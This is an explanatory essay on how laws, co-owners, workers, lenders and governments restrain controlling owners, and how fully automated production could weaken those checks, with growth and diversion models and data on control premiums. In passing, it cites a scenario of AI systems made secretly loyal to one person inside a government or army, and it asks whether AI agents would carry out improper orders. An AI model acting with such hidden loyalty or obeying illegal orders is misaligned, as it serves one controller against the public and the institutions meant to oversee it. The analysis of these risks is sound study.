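# Institutional checks on the owner of highly automated production

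## Ownership, control and the checks on an owner

Institutional checks on an owner are the laws, contracts and relationships that limit what a person in control of a company can do with what it produces. Workers can refuse a job, lenders can withhold money, fellow shareholders can vote or sue, and governments can tax a business, regulate it or break it up. Several of these checks work only because the owner needs other people. Automated production, in which AI systems and robots do most of the work, could reduce that need.

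Suppose one person controls a company whose robots mine its metal, build its machines and run its power stations, while its AI systems do the design and accounting. She wants to put half of next year's output into a monument on the Moon that few other people care about. Whether anyone could stop her depends partly on how much of the company she owns and partly on whether she still needs other people. No company works this way yet, so any answer has to be inferred from the experience of owners who did need workers, customers and lenders.

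### Owning a company and controlling it

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means distinguished three roles that everyday speech combines in the "owner" of a business: having an interest in it (standing to gain or lose by it), having power over it, and acting for it from day to day. A farmer who works his own land does all three. Nineteenth-century factory owners kept the interest and the power but hired managers to run the business from day to day. The large corporation also separated power from interest. Thousands of shareholders stood to gain or lose, while a much smaller group, which Berle and Means called "the control", made the decisions.

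Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, illustrated this separation with a child who owns a business while a guardian makes all its decisions. His practical test for control was the power to choose the board of directors, who appoint and supervise a company's top managers. His range began with a person who owns nearly all the shares, followed by a majority holder, someone who controls the votes through a legal device, and a large minority holder among scattered small ones. It ended with managers who own almost nothing and in practice pick their own board.

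A controlling shareholder, or controller, has enough votes to choose the board and decide most company matters. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance explained that when all shares carry the same voting rights, owning 51% of them guarantees control, and owning about 30% usually gives control in practice.

### Votes without the money

A shareholder's cash-flow rights are the fraction of a company's profits and value that belongs to them, and their voting rights are the fraction of the votes they can cast. *Supervoters and Stocks*, published for investors by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, says that these match at most companies because each share carries one vote. A company's founding documents can separate the two.

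With dual-class shares, votes are no longer proportional to cash-flow rights. The company issues two kinds of share, one carrying more votes than the other, often ten to one. Suppose a founder holds 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 900 shares with one vote each. The founder then has 10% of the cash-flow rights but 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53%. More generally, a founder who holds a fraction *f* of the shares, each with *k* votes while everyone else's carry one, casts *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. This is a majority when *f* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1), so at ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares.

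The largest example of a company with unequal voting rights is Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*. They found that about 10% of the US companies that went public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025. Musk's carmaker, Tesla, has only one class of share, and in 2025 he objected to building a "robot army" there if shareholders could then oust him.

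Control through a small investment is much older than that. Means described how the investment bank Dillon Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million carmaker, through voting shares that represented less than $2.25 million. He also described pyramids, in which one company holds a majority of a second, which holds a majority of a third. The first company can then control the third with an effective stake of little more than a quarter, and adding a fourth company lowers the stake at the bottom to about an eighth. By 1930 the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight large railroads with over $2 billion in assets through a pyramid in which they had invested less than $20 million.

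The size of the controller's remaining stake determines how much of the loss from a bad decision she bears herself. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) point out that managers of a company with scattered shareholders have to fear a takeover. A majority owner doesn't, but she bears most of any loss. A controller with a small stake faces neither pressure. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the governing documents of dual-class companies and found that over 80% of them would let the controller go below 10% of the equity and still be sure of keeping control. At Snap, the maker of Snapchat, the two founders could have sold down to a combined 2.8% and kept control.

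Adams and Ferreira are more cautious, judging the evidence on whether dual-class shares lower a company's value to be inconclusive. They also found no sign that chief executives stay longer at such companies. A founder with a good but unpopular idea may need protection to carry it out, but they acknowledge that any arrangement providing it also protects founders who are wrong.

### Three grades of private ends

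Private ends are uses that an owner wants for personal reasons. The Moon monument is one, but whether it wrongs anyone depends on who pays for it and whom it affects.

1. *Spending one's own income.* The owner takes her dividends, pays her taxes and buys a monument. This is ordinary spending on an unusual scale. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, trace the point to the economist Alfred Marshall, who accepted that a sole proprietor might regularly make choices that lose money, because the proprietor pays for them.
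2. *Steering a company that others partly own.* The owner has the company's robots build the monument. Her co-owners now pay for part of it, in profits they never receive.
3. *Gaining power over other people or over public institutions.* The owner has the robots build a private police force, or uses the company's AI systems to swing elections. People who own nothing in the company can suffer from this, and they have no shares to vote or sell.

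A controller who spends company money for her own benefit does so partly at co-owners' expense unless she owns the whole company. If a project costs the company *C*, is worth *B* to the controller personally, and brings in nothing else, a controller who owns a fraction *a* of the company gains whenever *B* is greater than *aC*. A sole owner has *a* = 1, so she builds a $1 billion monument only if it is worth more than $1 billion to her. With a 10% stake, she builds it if it is worth more than $100 million to her, and the other shareholders bear $900 million of the cost.

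A private benefit of control is anything a controller gains from control and does not share with the other shareholders. The most direct way to get one is tunnelling, or moving money or assets out of a company for the benefit of whoever controls it. Berle and Means gave the example of a shareholder who owns 60% of a company and makes a $1 million profit by selling it property. He loses $600,000 as a shareholder, so he gains $400,000 overall, and the other shareholders lose $400,000.

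Ma and Shleifer explain why tunnelling is harder to discourage than indulgence. A manager who spends a company dollar on a grand office may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from it, so even a modest shareholding makes the office not worth it to him. A dollar that he diverts into his own pocket is worth a full dollar to him, so by the arithmetic above he gains from the theft at any stake below 100%. A personal project, such as a monument, can fall anywhere between the office and the theft, and the owner's shareholding restrains her less the more she cares about the project.

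Power over others needs separate treatment because co-owners may not object to it. A company that captures its regulator might well become more valuable, which would benefit its shareholders. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways a small group might use AI to gain power, including placing systems secretly loyal to one person inside a government or an army, and growing rich enough to bypass existing institutions. Nobody has yet carried out one of these scenarios, but they show why "it is my own money" is a weaker defence for buying power than for building a monument. Other people bear the harm even if the owner's income is entirely hers.

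### What co-owners can do, and what happens when there are none

Directors, officers and some controllers owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally towards them. Berle and Means summarized the law on managers as requiring a decent amount of attention to the business, loyalty to the company's interests, and reasonable prudence. Their example of disloyalty is a director who secretly owns property and gets the company to buy it at an unfair price. The company can undo the sale or make him pay for the damage.

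The board normally decides whether a company sues, but the directors may be the wrongdoers or may owe their seats to the wrongdoer. A derivative suit gets around this by letting one shareholder sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller. Any damages go to the company, so the shareholder who sued receives nothing directly. Berle and Means saw this as a practical device, because money returned to the company benefits every shareholder in proportion to their holding.

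They valued such duties highly. Without these duties, they wrote, a share would be worth only what "the good nature or the good faith or the economic advantage" of the people in charge made it worth. Later economists trusted the law less. According to Ma and Shleifer, Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in an influential 1976 paper, relied instead on competition, lenders, shareholder votes, managers' pay and the threat of takeover. Ma and Shleifer themselves think market pressure works reasonably well against waste, but that stopping outright diversion requires law.

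An owner who holds 100% of the shares faces no check from co-owners. Means's example was the Ford Motor Company of his day, in which Henry Ford and his family held every share. He noted that when an owner holds only a majority, a compact minority can still challenge decisions at shareholders' meetings and in court. At Ford, nobody outside the family had a vote or a share that would entitle them to sue. Even if a court ordered a sole owner to compensate her company, the money would go to a company she wholly owned.

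Outside shareholders have a right to some information about the company and a financial reason to look into it. Under a sole owner, nobody automatically takes over that job. The loss of this check is appropriate in the case of the monument, since there are no co-owners to wrong, but it is a real loss in the case of a private police force.

### The other people with a hold on an owner

Means observed in 1931 that control has no sharp edge. Everyone from the president to the office boy has some power over a firm, as do its customers, its suppliers, its bankers and the government that taxes and polices it. For the owner of an automated company, the main levers besides co-owners' votes and suits are these:

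- Workers can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, by 80,000 Hours' figures. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that needing so many willing people limits how extreme a project can be. She expects AI labour to remove that limit.
- Customers can take their money elsewhere, provided there is an elsewhere. Lenders can turn down a loan or attach conditions to it, and Means noted that a bank may dictate policy to a company deeply in its debt. A company that made nearly everything it needed would presumably borrow less and so have less to fear from banks.
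- Courts can cancel a deal, award damages or forbid an action. They have to wait for somebody with the right to sue or prosecute, and they depend on officials to enforce their orders.
- Competition authorities can challenge mergers and abuses of market power, and in some cases seek a company's break-up. Their concern is harm to competition, so an extravagant monument gives them no reason to act.
- Legislatures set taxes and tax authorities collect them, and neither has to show that the owner did anything wrong. Legislatures can also rewrite the rules of ownership, within constitutional limits.
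- AI systems could refuse some orders, if their developers build them to. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law for this reason. In an automated company such refusals might do some of the work that employees' refusals do now, but an owner who also controlled the training could presumably train them away.

Few of these people have grounds to intervene when a sole owner pays for her monument out of taxed income, though a legislature could tax her more heavily, and whoever or whatever builds the monument could refuse. Far more of them would have grounds to act if she had a private police force, but it is uncertain whether they would still have the power to do so.

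### How large the largest companies are

Economic power is already very unequal. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men have a combined wealth of around $1 trillion. The wealth figure quickly became outdated, because Musk's 42% stake in SpaceX alone was worth about $740 billion at the listing valuation.

Yet no company's revenue is as much as 1% of world output. Fortune (2026) ranks Amazon as the largest by revenue, with $716.9 billion in 2025, just ahead of Walmart with $713.2 billion. World output that year was $118.35 trillion according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives almost the same figure. Amazon's revenue therefore equals about 0.6% of world output. Even that overstates its share, because revenue includes what a company pays other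 firms for the goods and services it uses, while output statistics count only the value it adds.

Profit is closer to what an owner could redirect today without shrinking the business. The most profitable company in 2025 was Google's parent Alphabet, which earned $132 billion by Fortune's count, about a third of its revenue and roughly 0.1% of world output. The rest of its revenue went on wages, suppliers, taxes and other costs. A company whose own robots and AI systems did most of the work of employees and suppliers would have fewer people to pay, and its owner could probably direct a much larger part of what it made.

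## Economic arguments: what automation does to an owner's power

Even Amazon accounts for only about 0.6% of world output, far too little to run an economy by itself. Economists disagree about whether automated production would let one company or person grow far beyond that. They also disagree about how much everyone else could restrain such an owner once she no longer needed their work. The two questions are separate, because even if ten rival owners divided production among themselves, workers couldn't restrain them by striking if those owners employed nobody.

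### Growing by reinvestment

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless governments or disasters interrupt this, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which AI and robots can do all the work.

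In the past, a shortage of labour limited what capital could earn. Machines needed people to run them, and a third hammer adds little to what one worker can do. When owners accumulated machines faster than the workforce grew, each extra machine earned less and each worker earned more. Trammell and Patel think this is why the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% in developed countries.

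The strength of this effect depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the standard model, if capital per worker grows by a factor *m*, the ratio of capital income to wages is multiplied by *m* to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If owners of capital receive a third of national income and capital per worker doubles, their share falls to a fifth when σ is 0.5 and rises to about 41% when σ is 2.

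Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, well below one, which is too low for the spiral Piketty described. Trammell and Patel agree that σ has been below one in the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They expect it to rise above one when machines can run other machines, because an extra robot would no longer need a worker to run it. Past estimates can't test this because no economy has yet had such machines.

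A high capital share would make incomes very unequal, because few people own much capital. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. For inequality to keep growing once the capital share is high, the richest owners also have to save more than others or earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect both. Large investors can earn higher returns because they can spread the cost of good advice over more money and buy into private companies that small investors can't reach. Private companies now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

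A lasting difference in growth rates compounds quickly. Suppose a firm makes 1% of world output and grows by 40% a year because it reinvests nearly everything, while the rest of the economy grows by 10%. The ratio of the firm's output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27, each year. The firm makes 10% of world output after ten years, half after about 19, and 93% after thirty. In general, a firm that starts with a share *s* and grows at a rate *g*, while the rest grows at a rate *r*, reaches half of world output after ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)) years.

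| Firm's starting share | Firm's growth per year | Everyone else's growth per year | Years until the firm makes half of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 10% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 40% | 30% | 62 |
| 1% | 15% | 10% | 103 |
| 1% | 40% | 40% | never |

The starting share makes little difference, because a firm a tenth the size needs only about ten more years. The gap between the two growth rates matters far more.

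In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to work out how fast they could grow together if machines did all the work and output went into building more capacity. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the new factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. He estimates that even an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double that output every 20 months, or grow about 52% a year.

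Most economists expect a few percentage points at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles that uses the same kind of tables, while people closer to AI development, such as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, imagine something much more radical. One reason for caution is weak links, an idea that Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If production requires many different tasks, the ones that machines do badly hold back the rest. Binder answers this kind of objection by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would be enough for the example above, in which total output is only about twelve times its starting level when the firm reaches half.

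But fast growth doesn't by itself increase one firm's share of output. The example requires one firm to outgrow the rest for 19 years, and Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. A head start doesn't make a firm grow faster than its rivals. If output doubles every year, a company with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its follower, and if both keep doubling, the ratio will be the same twenty years later. The leader pulls further ahead only if it saves a larger share of its output, earns a higher return on its savings, or uses its lead to block the follower, for instance by buying up the supply of chips.

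The firm also has to stay in one person's hands for all that time, with no government taxing the difference away. Founders sell shares to raise money, and they die and leave several heirs. Trammell and Patel themselves predict that wealth will concentrate among the people who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. They define the right amount by the Kelly rule, a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For example, an investment might triple the stake in 60% of years and lose all of it in the other 40%. Someone who puts in everything each year has the highest average result but a 99.4% chance of ruin within ten years. If she follows the Kelly rule, she puts in 40% each year, and her wealth typically grows by about 16% a year. Among people with equal savings rates and opportunities, those who invest roughly this way eventually own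 almost everything, though they could still number thousands of families.

Control could become more concentrated than ownership. Trammell and Patel observe that when large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones, people would gain by handing their savings to a few big investors for a share of the profits, if contracts made this easy enough. The savers would keep their cash-flow rights, but if they gave up their voting rights, whoever managed the pool would resemble the controllers with tiny stakes whom Bebchuk and Kastiel worried about, on a much larger scale.

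Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and a journalist or laboratory that publishes a finding earns little from it. A company with market power can still profit by building the finding into its products or keeping its own findings secret. AI widens this gap in earnings because it makes public information easier to exploit. Vincent and colleagues think that every combination of companies would then be more powerful than its parts, with no natural limit. They call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, would hold the money, the information and the market power.

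Only this argument explicitly ends with a single owner, and its last step is weak. Vincent and colleagues assert the gains from merging without measuring them, and large companies are harder to run. Cheap copying hurts AI companies too. As Vincent and colleagues acknowledge, some companies train their models on the outputs of a rival's best model, so the leader struggles to keep what it has learned to itself.

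### Whether AI companies can keep rivals out

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, described parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or dominated by a few firms. The usual reasoning is that training a model is expensive while running it is cheap, and that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which improves the model and attracts more users.

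Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute both parts in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now reproduce a model like V3 for about $5 million.

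Goldstein and Salib expect this kind of fast following to continue. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost $125 million to match two years later. Doubling a model's performance also takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a rival that accepts a slightly worse model can save a great deal of money. They also argue that user data matters much less than it did, because companies now improve models mainly by having them attempt hard problems with checkable answers.

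They also sketch a future in which world output grows by 10% a year until 2045, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins at about 1%, so each earns $100 billion, or 0.015% of world output. Alphabet's profit in 2025 was more than seven times as large a share. The background growth and time span are the same as in the reinvestment example, where one firm ended up making half of everything. The main difference is that a company with a 1% margin has almost nothing to reinvest.

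Goldstein and Salib make a good case about AI models, but they leave out chips, cloud computing and companies that own several stages of production. They accept that somebody elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains. A rival who can copy the robot company's AI model in six months would still lack its owner's copper deposit, factories and power stations. Rivals' ability to catch up quickly probably also depends on the leader selling or publishing its best models. A company that kept them for its own factories would give its followers much less to learn from.

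One economic argument is that governments should do nothing about market power in AI for now, because temporary high profits reward innovation. This argument is based on concerns about price and quality, and does not address what an owner might do with power over other people.

### Old fortunes and new kinds of capital

History gives another reason to doubt that today's richest owners would end up with everything. The online essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the idea that people could live comfortably off an AI economy just by owning its capital. When technology changes quickly, new kinds of capital appear, and people who own the old kinds can lose their relative position even if they keep all their property. Trammell and Patel themselves describe how, during the Industrial Revolution, wealth and eventually political power moved from landowning aristocrats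 to a middle class that valued thrift and experiment.

They expect this turnover to slow down. Much of it now comes from new firms that take customers from old ones and make their founders rich. If AI systems founded the new firms, those systems would still belong to somebody, most likely an existing owner. A commenter on their essay took the opposite view, drawing on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. The commenter argued that AI systems would know better than human investors which new kinds of capital were worth having, so the human share of all capital would fall to roughly zero and no human owners, whether one or many, would stay in control.

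The historical pattern is evidence that individual fortunes do not last, but it is weaker evidence that wealth will not stay concentrated. One dominant owner could replace another, and people without capital would be no better protected.

### What people could do while owners needed them

A strike works because it stops production. Suppose the owner of the robot company once employed 10,000 people who made $1 billion worth of goods a month. A two-month strike would have cost her $2 billion in output, so she had good reason to make any concession that cost her clearly less. Now robots do most of the work, and the remaining 200 employees account for 2% of output. If they strike for two months, she loses $40 million. But if only those 200 can restart the furnaces, they can still stop all production. Workers' leverage depends on how much production stops when they leave and how quickly the owner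 can replace them.

One person's refusal may be enough to stop an illegal order. If the order has to pass through 200 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that everyone complies is about 13%. With only ten people, it is about 90%. Soldiers and officials also watch one another, since refusing is safer for someone who expects others to refuse. A ruler or owner with obedient machines would avoid both problems, though whether AI agents would carry out improper orders is a question for experiments.

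The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson trace the spread of the vote to workers' leverage over elites. In their account, industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize, and elites came to fear revolution. A temporary concession would not have satisfied the workers, who could expect the elites to withdraw it once the danger had passed. Elites therefore extended the vote, which was much harder to take back. If automation removed the workers' power, elites would have less reason to respect their right to vote.

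Governments have also needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder compares a fully automated country to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore their people and often do. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) centres on the same comparison, arguing that resource-rich states neglect their citizens because their wealth comes from the ground rather than from taxes on people's work, and that AI could give every powerful actor the same incentive.

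Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that the power to strike could pass from workers to owners. If a whole country relied on a few AI companies, they could stage a national strike by shutting off its access to critical systems. He presents his scenario as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be disastrous. It has three mechanisms: concentration of the economy, the loss of mutual dependence between elites and workers, and a collapse in human productivity. The first two concern the power of owners. Concentration depends on how well the leading AI companies can keep rivals out, so Goldstein and Salib's argument would weaken the case for it. The loss of mutual dependence would happen even if the companies competed fiercely.

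*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond work. One of its authors, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, listed several things that keep a state under human control: people do its thinking, staff its security forces, and can revolt or vote. This author expects the state's dependence on people to fall in all these areas at about the same time as labour's share of income. That would make it hard for one check to compensate for the loss of another.

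When workers can no longer check the owner of a private company, the state is supposed to. But a government that drew much of its revenue from one company would depend on the company's owner, giving her the kind of leverage that workers had lost. She could also threaten to move the company abroad. Trammell and Patel expect automated capital to move between countries more easily than capital does now, because robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce and new investment would quickly outgrow existing capital. The government would still be in a stronger position than workers were, as long as its officials were willing to use its laws and police, which workers never had.

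### Whether people without leverage lose their rights

Rich countries already spend heavily on pensions, schools and care for people who do no paid work and so can't win much by striking, such as pensioners, young children and many disabled people. This suggests that votes, laws and family ties can protect people who have no economic leverage.

This is real evidence, but children and pensioners have so far lived only in societies that need most adults to work. Children will be workers later, and pensioners have working relatives who want the state to look after them. Carvalho also argues that advanced economies built their welfare states to head off socialist revolution. If so, today's pensions may exist partly because workers once posed a threat.

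Oil states come closer. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, at least if they are strong before the money arrives. Norway still needs workers and taxpayers, though, so it isn't a full test either.

Trammell and Patel are fairly optimistic about democracies that last into the automated period. Governments today hesitate to tax high incomes because they want people to work hard and start businesses. Full automation would remove that reason, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Redistribution, including proposals to spread the ownership of capital, could become politically easier.

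They also suggest that people no longer needed for production might keep some power because they could do damage. AI might, for example, put biological weapons within reach of many more people. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author found this unconvincing, because such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people around. The ability to cause mass destruction therefore looks like a poor substitute for the ability to withhold labour. Existing democratic institutions are a more credible protection, but nobody knows how long they would last without the pressures that helped to create them.

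### What experts expected in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI, including the centralization of power. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

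On average, the experts who estimated the risk from power centralization gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval: 12.1% to 24.8%). With practical and affordable countermeasures, the estimate fell to 11%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only one risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen more often, at 26.8%.

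The experts' 18% refers to a much broader risk than one person controlling the economy. They were judging the risk that AI concentrates power and resources in "certain entities or groups" and spreads the benefits unfairly. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy or a financial loss above $100 billion, a sum smaller than Alphabet's profit for 2025.

Only experts who reported relevant knowledge estimated each risk's severity, between 34 and 163 of them per risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than other experts. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do. Power centralization was among the risks on which the experts disagreed more, and there is no past frequency against which to correct their estimates. The study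 is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence for any particular number. Because its estimates stop at 2030, they may also miss most of what full automation would bring.

### Adding the owner's wishes to the models

The owners in these growth models save and invest, and none of them wants to spend output on a private project such as a monument on the Moon. Suppose the firm in the reinvestment example grows by 40% a year only if it reinvests everything, and its growth falls in proportion to what the owner diverts. If she spends half its output on private projects every year, growth drops to 20%, and the firm takes 53 years instead of 19 to reach half of world output. If she does so for only one year, the firm reaches that share about eight months later.

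Competition could therefore restrain an owner who repeatedly undertook such projects, because rivals who saved more would overtake her. It would do little to prevent a single monument, however large, and nothing once she had no serious rivals.

The theoretical results so far require only arithmetic and a few assumptions. Theory also shows that the larger outcome depends on the gap between one owner's growth and everyone else's, how fully machines can replace workers, and whether any remaining group of people can still halt production. But it can't determine those values before automated production exists. The growth models also leave out boards, courts and co-owners who might object, so they can't predict how much a controller would take for herself under their scrutiny. The only evidence on that comes from controllers of existing companies.

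## Statistical studies of what controlling owners take

For more than a century, controlling owners have run companies that other people partly owned, so economists can study how much these owners took for themselves. Economists can rarely observe the amount directly. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) explains that a controlling owner can keep only what other shareholders can't prove in court was taken, because they would otherwise sue to get it back. Most studies therefore estimate the amount from what investors pay for shares in a company with a controlling owner, what a buyer pays to take control, and how much more a share costs if it carries votes.

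### A model of diversion

Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that a manager takes fewer perks from a company the more of it he owns. *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) applies this idea to a controlling shareholder in a formal model and adds the effect of the law.

A slightly more general version of their model covers personal projects as well as theft. A controller owns a fraction *a* of a company and diverts a fraction *s* of its value to a project of her own. Each diverted dollar is worth *b* dollars to her. Diversion also costs her *ks*²/2 per dollar of company value, because she has to set up intermediary companies and take legal risks, and every further dollar is harder to get away with. The number *k* is higher where the law protects other shareholders better. Per dollar of company value, she ends up with

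*a*(1 − *s*) + *bs* − *ks*²/2.

The first term is her share of what she leaves in the company, the second is what the project is worth to her, and the third is the cost of diverting the money. Diverting slightly more gains her *b* per dollar, loses her *a*, and adds *ks* to her costs. She stops when *b* − *a* = *ks*, which gives

*s* = (*b* − *a*)/*k*.

If *a* is larger than *b*, the controller diverts nothing. La Porta and colleagues set *b* at 1, which describes money she takes directly for herself. The table uses 0.8, for a project that she values at 80 cents for every dollar it costs.

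| Controller's stake | Share of company value diverted if *k* = 2 | Part of this that other shareholders pay for | Share diverted if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 48.4% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| 9.1% | 35% | 32% | 14% |

The controlling owner with 9.1% of the shares diverts a little over twice as much as the one with 48.4%, but costs the other shareholders about four times as much. Stronger law can make up for a small stake. At *k* = 5, the 9.1% owner diverts slightly less than the 48.4% owner does at *k* = 2.

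If a sole owner values each dollar spent on a monument on the Moon at $1.20, then according to the formula she spends 10% of the company on it when *k* is 2, all of it her own money. She would probably spend more, because *k* mostly reflects the difficulty of getting money past other shareholders, and she has no other shareholders. In this model, her spending is limited by how quickly she loses interest in monuments.

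In the formula, each percentage point of stake that a controller sells adds the same amount to what she diverts. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that each point sold adds more harm than the last. Suppose an action is worth $100 million to the controller. If she owns 30% of the company, she gains from the action as long as it costs the company less than $333 million. At 25% the limit rises to $400 million, and going from 10% to 5% raises it from $1 billion to $2 billion. Their controller either takes the action or doesn't, and her only deterrent is the loss on her own shares, whereas La Porta and colleagues' controller can divert a little or a lot and finds each extra dollar harder to take. Building a monument is closer to the all-or-nothing choice, because a partly built monument is of little use. Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples include a strategy that a controller prefers because it improves her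 legacy or moves the world in a direction she favours.

### How small a controlling stake can get

The 9.1% stake in the table is 1/11, the smallest stake that keeps half the votes when the controller's shares carry ten votes each. Ten votes a share is the most common arrangement, but some companies have used more. The ride-hailing company Lyft and the image-sharing site Pinterest went public with twenty votes a share, which lowers the minimum to 1/21, or 4.8%. The founder of the games company Zynga had seventy votes a share, for a minimum of about 1.4%. Of the 122 controlled dual-class companies that Bebchuk and Kastiel examined, 19% used nonvoting shares, which allow a controller's stake to fall almost to nothing.

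A quarter of the companies wrote control directly into their governing documents. The Ford family, which owned the whole car company when Means wrote about it, had 1.78% of the equity by early 2015. It still had 40% of the votes, because Ford's charter guarantees the family that percentage however few shares it owns. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the board with less than 11% of the equity.

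These thresholds assume that everybody votes. Small investors vote less often than institutions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), so a large shareholder's share of the votes cast can exceed her share of the stock. If the public leaves 30% of its votes unused, a controller with ten votes a share can win with 6.5% of the equity.

### What buyers pay for control

In January 1999 the Ofer brothers' investment company bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family for 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, the same shares traded on the stock exchange at 363. The Ofers' shares entitled them to the same dividends as everyone else's, so they apparently expected control to bring them something extra. Their 40% premium on 53% of the company comes to about 21% of the value of all its shares.

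Dyck and Zingales (2004) applied this method to 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because control also has drawbacks, such as having too much of one's wealth in a single company or taking the blame when it fails.

The United States was near the bottom of the range. In the 2002 version of the study, which used 412 sales, the American average was 1.8%, or 3.5% after an adjustment for buyers who were expected to run the company better than the sellers had. Even 3.5% would be about $62 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX listed.

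Dyck and Zingales used investors' reactions to check whether buyers had overpaid. If so, the buyers' own share prices should have fallen when they announced the deal, but on average these rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5%. Foreign buyers from countries with stronger shareholder rights also paid less than other foreign buyers. This makes sense if buyers were paying for the chance to extract money and those from countries with stronger rights expected to be less free to do it.

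The method is poor at measuring the value an owner places on personal projects. A buyer pays for what she could get out of the company herself, so she won't pay extra because the previous owner wanted to build a monument on the Moon. An owner strongly attached to such a project may also refuse any price a buyer would offer, and then the company never enters the sample. The estimates are therefore much better evidence about money that any controller would like to have than about one owner's unusual wishes.

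A control premium also measures the controller's gain, which can be much smaller than the other shareholders' loss. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, an owner with 9.1% of the shares would accept a loss to the company of up to eleven times her private gain. In the worst case, a private benefit worth 3.5% of the company could therefore come with a 38% fall in the company's value.

### The price of a vote

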